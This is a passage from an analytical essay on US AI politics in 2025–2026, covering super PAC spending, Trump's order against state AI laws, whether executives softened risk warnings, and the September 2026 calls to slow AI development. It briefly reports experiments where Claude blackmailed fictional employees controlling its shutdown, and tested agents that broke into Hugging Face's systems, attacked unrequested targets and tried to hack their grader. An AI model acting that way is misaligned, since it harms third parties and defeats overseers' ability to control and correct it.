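| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Ricketts |

A Democrat ran in five of these races and won all five, whichever network had spent money there. In the sixth, Ricketts faced an independent. Party therefore predicts the results better than AI money does. Six races in a strong Democratic year cannot show that either network changed an outcome, especially since the spending in most of them was modest and came months earlier, in the primaries. But they are evidence that a politician can survive the industry's hostility.

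Graham's defeat hurt Leading the Future most, because Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points. Andrews called Graham "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters across the country rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that night. Their complaints about data centres concern electricity bills, water and land, not human extinction, though a few candidates connected the subjects. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology tycoons were building bunkers while warning that their own AI could end humanity.

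The most useful results for Anthropic came in individual races. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat with Public First's help, and so did Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. The candidates Leading the Future helped elect may prove less loyal than its donors hoped. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails, and Byron Donalds, the new Republican governor of Florida, came out for state AI rules after the network spent more than $2 million supporting him.

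### The order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws by executive order, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against doing so. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and funding conditions. It told the attorney general to create a task force within 30 days solely to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance by arguing that they interfere with commerce between states or conflict with federal rules. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify the state laws that the administration considers onerous. States with such laws would lose access to federal broadband money not needed for building networks, and other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants. The order also asked for a bill to override state AI laws, with an exception for child safety.

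A draft of the order that circulated in November criticised SB 53 for resting on speculation about catastrophic risk. The signed order instead cited Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as its example. The change spared Anthropic a direct rebuke, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act remained open to the same lawsuits.

The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. Axios reported that early that year the White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop his AI transparency bill. Fiefia then attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate, won in June, and said he would keep working on the issue. White House staff were lobbying Congress for a federal law to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

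The order hurts Anthropic only indirectly. It places no duty or penalty on any company, and any lawsuit would be against the states. But if a court struck down SB 53, Anthropic would lose a law it had spent money and political goodwill to pass. A federal override would hurt the company mainly if nothing replaced the state rules, and Public First Action's stated aim is to oppose efforts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards".

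The threat did not immediately stop states from passing AI laws. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that December, and Illinois had its own law by June. It is harder to know how many legislators in other states held back bills for fear of losing broadband money.

### The voters and the Republican dissenters

Public opinion favours regulation. In a Gallup poll in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed AI down, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer such rules. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among Republicans. On a broader question that year, the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

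Voters remained wary of AI in 2026. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent said its risks outweighed its benefits, and in NBC's exit poll in November two-thirds said it would do society more harm than good.

None of these questions asked about mass death or loss of control. Gallup's wording combined safety with data security, which many people worry about for ordinary reasons, and someone can think AI harmful because it threatens their job. AI also ranked 29th of the 39 issues that Blue Rose Research tested with more than 6,000 people. A well-funded opponent can more easily fight a rule that voters favour but seldom base their vote on, which may explain why Leading the Future thought its money would be effective. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thought members of Congress would fear voters more than the pro-AI money.

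Some prominent Republicans had sided with the warnings long before that. In September 2025 Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems to federal testing before release, including for loss of control. The bill is far stricter than SB 53. In October 2025 Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Amodei has never called for a measure that strong. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican whom Public First supported, has introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks.

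Hawley and Bannon are hard to dismiss as woke, and neither has a product to sell the Pentagon or a rival to shut out of the market. Their position makes it difficult to treat concern about catastrophic risk as a Democratic cause, as Sacks and Krishnan had tended to do. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats in the new Congress will need votes from Republicans like Hawley to reach that number, and Trump can still veto a bill that passes.

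## Whether executives changed what they said

An executive who warns about AI could anger officials, lose contracts or unsettle investors, and might decide that the warning isn't worth it. Executives' statements between 2023 and August 2026 offer some evidence that this happened. But the clearest change came from Altman, whom the administration had not attacked. Amodei, whom it attacked most, grew more outspoken about catastrophic risk and more careful in what he said about Trump.

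### Pressure without an order

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of the chilling effect in a 1978 article, *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*. Nobody can be sure where a court will draw the line between lawful and unlawful speech, and courts make mistakes, so a cautious person avoids saying some things that are lawful. Schauer argued that wrongly silencing someone does more harm than wrongly letting them speak, so judges should err on the side of allowing speech.

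For AI executives, most of the uncertainty is about what officials will do. The Constitution clearly protects a warning about catastrophic risk, but in October 2025 Amodei could not know whether anyone in government would punish one, or how long a court would take to undo the damage. When penalties came, Anthropic waited four weeks for a provisional order against them and six months for a final ruling, and it lost its challenge to one of the penalties. These risks give even a company that expects to win in court reason to be careful about what it says.

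Officials can also quiet people by jawboning, which means pressuring them without any law or formal penalty. The Supreme Court set a limit on this in Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned his unsold copies. The justices held that this was censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's "thinly veiled threats".

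In National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024) the Court applied the same idea to pressure through a third party. The association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The justices unanimously let the case proceed. An official may criticise an opinion forcefully and urge others to shun the people who hold it, but may not threaten government action to suppress it. Courts consider the official's tone and authority, whether listeners took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

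By that standard, Sacks's posts of October 2025 were probably lawful criticism. The unnamed White House official who told Leading the Future's donors to "think twice" came closer to a threat but named no penalty. Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic most resembles what the association alleged, because he tried to use other companies to punish Anthropic.

It is much harder to prove that pressure changed what anybody said. In Murthy v. Missouri, decided a few weeks after Vullo, two states and several social media users complained that Biden's officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. Some platforms had begun to restrict such posts before the officials pressed them. Mark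 Zuckerberg wrote to Congress that August that the pressure on Meta had been wrong and that he regretted not being more outspoken about it, but he accepted that the decisions had been Meta's own. Anyone studying AI executives has the same difficulty separating the effect of official pressure from what a company already wanted to do.

People also comply before anyone threatens them, which the historian Timothy Snyder calls anticipatory obedience. In the spring of 2025 Trump issued orders against several law firms whose lawyers or clients he disliked, restricting their access to government buildings and work. Nine large firms made deals with him and promised a total of nearly $1 billion in free legal services, though some had not yet received an order. The firms that sued won in the trial courts. Executives in other industries could weigh both outcomes without hearing from the White House themselves.

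### What speaking could cost Anthropic

In the simplest model, a company stays silent when p × L is greater than V, where p is how much speaking raises the chance of a penalty, L is the size of the penalty, and V is what speaking is worth to the company. Because p is only the added chance, a company that officials would punish anyway for its contract terms loses nothing extra by issuing a warning.

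In October 2025, the most visible thing Anthropic stood to lose was its Pentagon agreement, worth about $100 million a year. It stood to lose more if officials could also frighten away the Pentagon's contractors. Enterprise customers provided about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. If the share was the same in October, when annualized revenue was $7 billion, those customers were worth $5.6 billion a year. Nobody has published how much of this came from companies with defence contracts, but a quarter would be $1.4 billion. Anthropic later told Judge Lin that it expected to lose between half and all of its revenue from such clients. If a quarter is right, the total loss, including the Pentagon agreement, would be $800 million to $1.5 billion a year.

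V is harder to estimate, but Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are a rough guide. The company gave $40 million in 2026 to promote policies closely tied to its warnings, so speaking in favour of those policies was probably worth at least that much to it.

| | Agreement alone | Plus half of contractors' business | Plus all of contractors' business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly loss (L) | $100 million | $800 million | $1.5 billion |
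| Share of $7 billion revenue | 1.4% | 11% | 21% |
| Added risk at which silence pays, if V is $40 million | 40% | 5% | 2.7% |

If only the agreement was at stake, Anthropic should have kept issuing warnings unless a warning raised the chance of a penalty by 40 percentage points. If the contractors' business was also at stake, an increase of 5 points or less would have justified silence. A boycott is therefore a much stronger deterrent to speech than a cancelled contract, which is why Lin's ruling against the commercial ban matters for speech.

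The figures exaggerate the danger somewhat, because a company that loses a customer also saves the cost of serving it. The bigger weakness is the assumption that V, the value an executive places on giving a warning, is $40 million. An executive who believes that AI could kill a large part of humanity will value a warning at more than that, and might accept almost any commercial loss to give it. But an executive who sincerely believes this can also go quiet, reasoning that a company in favour with the government can do more good than one in a lawsuit.

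If the model is roughly right, several things should follow:

- Companies that depend most on the government, or on customers who do, should go quiet first.
- Executives should be most careful while a penalty looks likely but avoidable, or when officials might still lift it.
- They should drop whatever officials resent most. If that is criticism of Trump, warnings about biological weapons can continue.
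- They should be more careful in public than in private.

### Altman before the Senate

Altman testified to Senate committees in May 2023 and again in May 2025, so his statements are the easiest of any executive's to compare over time. In 2023, he called for government intervention and licensing and said that AI "creates serious risks", according to DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*. He also wanted developers to test their models internally and externally before release and publish the results, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported.

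By the second hearing, Altman had reversed his position on testing. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, he said proposals to make developers vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". Senator Maria Cantwell then asked the four witnesses whether they needed standards from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman said, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

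Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), gave safety three sentences out of four pages. He wrote that AI's new abilities would "create new risk areas" and that OpenAI therefore tests its models relentlessly. He predicted that the good would outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude". He did not mention extinction, loss of control or weapons. Most of the statement was about American leadership, new data centres and Stargate, the $500 billion infrastructure project he had announced with Trump.

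Altman spent less time on the dangers of powerful AI even though he thought it was close. He wrote that OpenAI was confident of building AI with human-level ability in many fields during Trump's term, so he probably didn't change his emphasis because the technology had turned out weaker than he feared.

The audience had changed too. Fortune described the lawmakers at the 2025 hearing as "largely friendly and deferential". Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, opened it by attacking European regulation and complaining that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported similar rules in America. Altman said Cruz had inspired him to leave his script. He told a story about learning to program as a boy in St. Louis and added, "I don't want to live in Europe either." His spoken opening mentioned no danger from AI.

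But pressure from the chairman doesn't explain Altman's answer by itself. The other witnesses at the hearing were the heads of the chip company AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Microsoft's president Brad Smith, and they all answered yes to Cantwell's question about standards.

Altman's warnings had become softer and more patriotic. His rejection of mandatory testing was a separate change, in lobbying, because somebody can believe that a danger is serious and still think a particular law would do more harm than good. The timing also fits poorly with punishment as an explanation, since he changed his testimony five months before the White House attacked a frontier developer by name. If he was responding to Trump's officials, he was probably trying to earn favours or avoid trouble that had not yet started. He had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund in late 2024, according to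 Futurism's *Agnus Amodei*, and Stargate would be easier to build with the government's help.

### Amodei, from the statement to the apology

In the last months of 2025, Anthropic also spoke mainly about America's lead. Amodei had left the language of fear out of his October statement, and in December his head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, testified to a Senate subcommittee about China. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators that if they remembered one point, it should be that advanced chips and the tools to make them were the main controllable factor that could let China catch up. He praised Trump's first administration for restricting exports and faulted Biden's, in which he had served, for acting too slowly.

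This is weaker evidence of a chill than it looks, because the hearing was about China and a witness would naturally talk about China. Chhabra also asked the administration to keep blocking sales to China of chips close in power to Nvidia's best, such as the H200. The administration later allowed H200 sales. A company that only wanted to please officials would have left that request out.

The next month, Amodei returned to the dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on his website. He asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He thought a competent security official might call it the most serious threat to national security in a century. The dangers he listed included AI systems that pursue their own goals, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and governments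 or companies that use it to seize power. He described experiments in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button, and noted that other companies' models often did the same.

Amodei did soften his tone. He rejected the view that disaster is inevitable, complained about people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way, and asked for limited rules until there was better evidence. He wrote that the most alarming voices of 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash certain. This was calmer than Clark's talk of a creature in the dark. But Amodei also discussed ways an AI system might come to exterminate humanity, and he wrote that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about. His calls for limited rules also predated the White House attacks on him, since he had already asked for transparency laws.

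Amodei also wrote in the essay that many people around him had told him to stop arguing for regulation and export controls because it "could lead to unfavorable treatment". He answered that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been making these arguments. This was not a very strong reply, because customers buy Claude for its abilities, and the growth is little evidence of what officials might do. The ban on Anthropic's products came a month later. But he had heard the warning and published anyway, as the model would predict for someone who puts a high value on V.

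He also observed that technology companies were reluctant to criticise the government. The fairest comparison for Amodei is with his own earlier essays, which he published in the same place for much the same readers. In October 2024 he wrote mostly about the benefits of AI. In January 2026 he wrote mostly about its risks, saying he was now telling the truth about the situation "more explicitly and with greater urgency". In June he asked for binding regulation. His warnings grew stronger over this period, whereas a chilling effect should have weakened them.

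Amodei used patriotic language more heavily when the Pentagon's deadline was a day away. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) opens with his belief in the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies. He still refused Hegseth's terms in that statement, and the patriotic language let him present the refusal as a disagreement between people on the same side.

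Amodei was less diplomatic in private. On 27 February, within hours of Trump's ban and of OpenAI's announcement of its own Pentagon deal, he sent his staff a 1,600-word memo. The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026) announced the memo's publication on 4 March. Much of the memo was about OpenAI. Amodei guessed that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater," because a model cannot tell whether a human is supervising a weapon or whether the data it is analysing came from Americans. He also wrote that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk. He thought the phrase covered exactly the kind of surveillance he feared, and found the request "very suspicious".

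According to The Decoder, he then gave what he considered the real reasons the government disliked Anthropic. He said the company had not donated to Trump, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had. (Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, in addition to their $25 million for Leading the Future.) He also said that Anthropic, unlike Altman, had not given Trump "dictator-style praise", and that it had supported AI regulation, told the truth about policy questions "like job displacement", and kept to its red lines.

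Amodei's list covers all four triggers. Donations and praise are partisan ties, support for regulation is lobbying, and the red lines are contract terms. The truths he mentions are a kind of warning, but his only example is job losses, which are not a catastrophic risk. The memo, which he wrote in a few hours while angry, cannot prove what officials were thinking. It is better evidence of what he thought when he was not writing for officials, and in it he did not say that the government was punishing Anthropic for warning about the end of humanity.

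The Information reported that Amodei had been trying to reach a compromise before the memo leaked, and suggested that his best hope might now be a full apology, at least for the remark about praise. The White House had also been looking for a way to calm things down, according to *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* (Albergotti, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the memo infuriated officials and pushed them to carry out the supply chain risk designation.

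The dates don't fit this account well. The Pentagon dated its two designations 3 March, the day before The Information published the memo, and Michael was still emailing Amodei about a contract draft on 4 March. Officials may have seen the memo earlier, or might have withdrawn the designations if it had never leaked, but they had at least prepared the documents before the memo was published.

On 5 March, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologised for the memo's tone. He wrote that it had been a difficult day for the company and that the memo did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He offered to keep supplying Claude to the military at nominal cost during the transition, and added that Anthropic had "much more in common with the Department of War than we have differences". Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like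 A Hostage Note* called this "corporate groveling".

The criticism is partly fair. Amodei did not say which of the memo's claims he still believed, so a reader could take the apology as a retreat from all of them. But he kept both of his limits on military use and still planned to sue, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) noted. The memo had undermined a conciliatory position he had already taken in public. He had used the line about having more in common at a Morgan Stanley conference on the evening of 3 March, before the leak.

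Investors were pushing Amodei the same way. According to The Decoder's summary, Reuters reported that he had spoken to Andy Jassy of Amazon and that venture firms were looking for a solution through their contacts in the administration. One person called the dispute "an ego and diplomacy problem". Yet Amodei could not give in without losing employees and customers who admired his stand, and Claude had briefly become the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. In the model's terms, both the penalty for speaking and the benefit from it had grown.

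Amodei's remarks about Trump therefore fit the model fairly well. He was harsher in private than in public, and he apologised for what officials resented most while they might still have lifted the penalty. His warnings about catastrophic risk don't fit it. In April, with the designation still in force and the lawsuits pending, Anthropic described Mythos as too dangerous to release to the public. In June, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models, and in August, as Kahn reported, he was still defending the practice of talking about risks.

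### Clark, Hassabis and Zuckerberg

Clark's language became milder. In October 2025 he told an audience of AI specialists that he was "deeply afraid". When Thompson interviewed him the following March, he said that it would be "negligent" not to mention that humanity could get the technology wrong, and that companies do not spend enough time on the positive changes. He declined to endorse Amodei's forecast that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment as high as 20 per cent. He said society could choose otherwise, and that big changes in employment usually take a long time.

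This might be a chilling effect, but the difference in audience explains it about as well. In his October talk, Clark was trying to get worried insiders to admit their feelings, while Thompson was asking him, for a general readership, why his company insists on frightening people. Clark also avoided discussing the talks with the Pentagon, but almost any executive would have done so with a lawsuit less than three weeks old.

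Hassabis changed his message least. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. In interviews in 2025 he said he wanted an international research centre for advanced AI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and a monitoring body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In the summer of 2026 he proposed the FINRA-style industry body that Sacks attacked. His employer does a lot of business with the government, so the simple model predicts more caution than he showed. A likely reason is that he presented his ideas as technical proposals and stayed out of arguments about Trump, which kept p low.

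He did add the national framing in February 2025, two weeks after the inauguration, when he and a colleague wrote in a Google post that democracies should lead in developing AI. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance the same day.

Zuckerberg had not given a warning that he could retract. In 2024 he argued that open models would make the world safer. If anything, he became slightly more cautious, writing in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. A year later he was again warning about regulatory capture. Meta was on good terms with the White House during this period, so fear of officials can't explain why he mentioned the dangers more in 2025 than in 2024.

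An executive might respond to pressure by falling silent, softening the wording, adding patriotic framing, or carrying on. The table applies these categories to the statements above. It separates what Amodei said about catastrophic risk from what he said about Trump, because the two changed in opposite directions.

| Speaker and subject | Earlier | Later | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, danger of AI | "Serious risks" that need government intervention (May 2023) | "New risk areas", in three sentences (May 2025) | Softer wording and patriotic framing |
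| Amodei, catastrophic risk | Extinction statement (May 2023) | January essay and call for binding rules (2026) | Warnings continued and grew stronger, with some patriotic framing |
| Amodei, Trump | "Feudal warlord" (2024), staff memo (February 2026) | Apology for tone (March 2026) | Softer wording |
| Clark, danger of AI | "Deeply afraid" (October 2025) | "Negligent" not to mention the risks (March 2026) | Softer wording |
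| Hassabis, danger of AI | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Proposal for an industry regulator (summer 2026) | Warnings continued, with some patriotic framing |
| Zuckerberg, danger of AI | Did not sign the extinction statement (May 2023) | "Novel safety concerns" (July 2025) | No earlier warning to change |

Nobody in the table fell silent, but this is almost no evidence that executives felt free to speak, because a list of prominent quotations will always miss those who decided not to give interviews. The nonprofit leaders who spoke anonymously in October 2025 are better evidence of silence than any famous chief executive's statements. Companies can also speak through someone else. When the Pentagon announced its plan to designate Anthropic, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Nvidia and OpenAI wrote to the department to express concern. A joint letter spreads the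 risk among members, so no single company has to stand out to officials.

OpenAI also spoke up under its own name when its national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said at a conference that the company was working to get the designation removed. At about the same time, Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, which Fortune (2026) read as aimed at Anthropic. OpenAI could thus oppose the penalty while its chief executive criticised the penalised company, a fairly safe way to disagree with the government.

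### Other reasons to change

Altman's shift began while Biden was still president and the election was undecided. In July 2024 he argued in The Washington Post that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one, and he used nearly the same words in his Senate statement ten months later. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the failed California safety bill. Amodei's patriotic framing dates from about the same time. In his October 2024 essay he proposed that a coalition of democracies should keep the lead in AI and use it to bargain with other countries. This is strong evidence that competition with China, and the wish for Washington's help with it, shaped both men's language before the Trump administration could pressure them.

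Competition between companies plausibly explains the rest of Altman's change. When he asked for licences in 2023, ChatGPT was six months old and OpenAI had a clear lead. By May 2025 Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had strong models, and he told senators that the cost of using a given level of AI fell about tenfold every year. By then, waiting a few months for testing could hurt a company far more than in 2023. Competition explains his opposition to testing better than it explains his silence about extinction, though an executive who no longer wants a law has less reason to describe the danger that would justify it.

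Executives' beliefs may have changed too. Altman had watched hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without a catastrophe, and might reasonably have concluded that releasing models gradually is safer than he had thought. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same years, writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Both men's beliefs suited their businesses at the time, so without private documents, outsiders can't tell whether an executive changed his mind or only his strategy.

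Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public did not stop Amodei from discussing catastrophe. Kahn reported that by August 2026 the company was preparing a sale for as early as the autumn, after a funding round in May that valued it at $965 billion. A coming sale should make executives more careful, because American securities law restricts how a company may promote itself beforehand and requires a written list of the risks investors face. Lawyers tend to move alarming statements out of interviews and into that list. Amodei nonetheless published a long defence of his warnings on X, where he rarely appears. The planned sale might still have influenced his wording, particularly his support for the administration's reported testing plan.

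Competition also best explains a policy change that critics often mistake for a change in speech. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules that tie its safeguards to the abilities of its models, and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate protections. Semafor reported that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pressure from Hegseth is a less likely cause. The change took effect on 24 February, the day he met Amodei, but a company can hardly rewrite such a policy in an afternoon. Hegseth wanted the two limits on military use removed, and nobody has reported that he asked about the pause.

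Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept warning that AI is dangerous. Keeping the promise would have lost it time and revenue, while repeating the warning mainly loses it political goodwill. A company acting out of fear of the government would probably have kept the safeguards quietly and stopped the speeches, so commercial pressure fits Anthropic's choice much better. Its beliefs may also have changed, because a month earlier Amodei had written of the policy that it is easy to draw lines that "turn out to be silly in retrospect". Critics can fairly say that Anthropic's warnings count for less now that it has abandoned a promise to act on them. But that criticism is about the company's conduct, since its executives went on issuing the same warnings.

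### How to measure it

Journalists have described these changes without measuring them. Lima-Strong, for example, reasonably called Altman's second appearance "a notable shift in posture". There seems to be no published text analysis that codes AI executives' statements by speaker, date and audience. The comparisons above rest on a few prominent documents, and a different selection might give a different result.

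In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney measured a chilling effect on Wikipedia readers. He found that traffic to 48 articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after the June 2013 revelations about American surveillance, and he compared it with traffic to other articles to check that people had not simply stopped using the site. A study of executives would also need an event with a known date and a comparison group.

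The sample should include all testimony, essays, interviews and investor calls from leaders of the main AI companies since January 2023. Coders who do not know the date or the speaker would mark each sentence that mentions mass death or loss of control, and separately mark patriotic framing, criticism of the president and requests for regulation. The exposed group would be companies that earn a substantial share of their revenue from the federal government and its contractors. Researchers could compare them with foreign developers, such as Mistral in France, and scientists with no contracts to lose, such as Hinton and Bengio.

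Suppose, with invented numbers, that exposed executives mentioned catastrophic risk in 20 of every 1,000 sentences before January 2025 and in 12 afterwards, while the comparison group went from 20 to 15. The exposed group's rate fell by 8 and the comparison group's by 5. A change in the general mood or in the technology could account for the shared fall of 5, and the remaining 3 would be the estimated effect of pressure. Researchers should repeat the comparison around 14 October 2025, when Sacks attacked Anthropic, and 27 February 2026, when Trump banned its products. They should also check whether the two groups' rates were already diverging before 2025, because Altman's 2024 article suggests they might have been.

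The study would have real weaknesses. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so one talkative chief executive could decide the result. Officials chose Anthropic for reasons connected with what it said, so its exposure was not random. The comparison group could also become more cautious, since a French company may want American customers and a Canadian professor may want an American visa. Court cases may be more useful than counting speeches, because they reveal the emails and drafts in which executives discuss what to avoid saying.

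## September 2026, when several chief executives warned at once

The warnings of September 2026 are the strongest challenge so far to the idea that official pressure had silenced AI executives. Anthropic was still under the Pentagon's designation and was preparing to sell shares, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away. These were good reasons for a frightened chief executive to wait, but Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, and within days Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him.

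### A letter, break-ins and a resignation

The call to slow down had begun among employees six weeks earlier. On 28 July, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed the letter, and so did Clark, whose October 2025 talk had raised the same fear of AI systems designing their successors.

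The AI lab employees who signed the open letter asked only for the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary, not for anyone to slow it down yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The newsletter writer thezvi nevertheless called it the most important open letter in years in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. By then it had 1,224 signatures, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

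Altman went a little further the next day. He told reporters on Capitol Hill that he and White House officials had discussed "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fourteen months earlier he had argued in the Senate against compulsory testing. He evidently thought he could now discuss restraint with the White House without harming his company.

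That summer the public also learned that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, warned that his former employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by developing self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that could outperform people at every cognitive task. Asianet Newsable reported that he thought the race to build such AI could threaten humanity by the end of the decade. Some Anthropic employees publicly backed him.

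### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He argued that, left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

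He accepted that the break-in had hurt nobody and done little economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months, a group with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast can be checked, since the period he named runs from March to September 2027.

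Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anybody or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can go wrong in instructive ways, and he thought that even a year or two more work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This is a better argument than a general plea for caution because he specified what the time is for. It also makes his proposal easier to criticise, since a slowdown would be wasted if safety research did not speed up.

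His plan had three steps, which he said companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a permanent team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
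3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, allowing for the difficulty of checking whether the others comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other companies. He said pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. He wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The plan therefore depended on help from an administration that had tried to ban his company's products.

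Amodei acknowledged that warning people about AI had led to accusations of "doomerism" and regulatory capture against Anthropic. He did not name Sacks or Trump when he listed those accusations.

### What the others agreed to

Altman wrote that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, which commits it to only the first of the three steps.

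Musk, who had sided with Sacks against Anthropic eleven months earlier, replied, "Dario is right." But he went on to say that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much smaller change than Amodei wanted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not a public product, so a rule about public release would not have stopped them.

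Hassabis had already proposed his FINRA-style industry body that summer, and Outlook India's account of the replies quoted no new statement from him. Zuckerberg did not join the call to slow down. When he commented on AI safety at the end of the month, he praised companies for promising internal controls and audits, which they can adopt without slowing down.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed Amodei's plan, and noted that Anthropic and xAI were meanwhile raising money to build stronger models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition for profit makes serious harm more likely. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares, and was telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.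 He asked whether the industry should police itself at all, and thought Amodei already had too much power.

Karpf's objection is fair, because a leading company loses less from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up. But it applies only to Amodei, since Altman's and Musk's companies had fallen behind and would gain less from keeping their current positions.

### The administration's answer

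Trump rejected the idea of new restraints on 14 September. He said the industry was already regulated enough, CBS News reported, and Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

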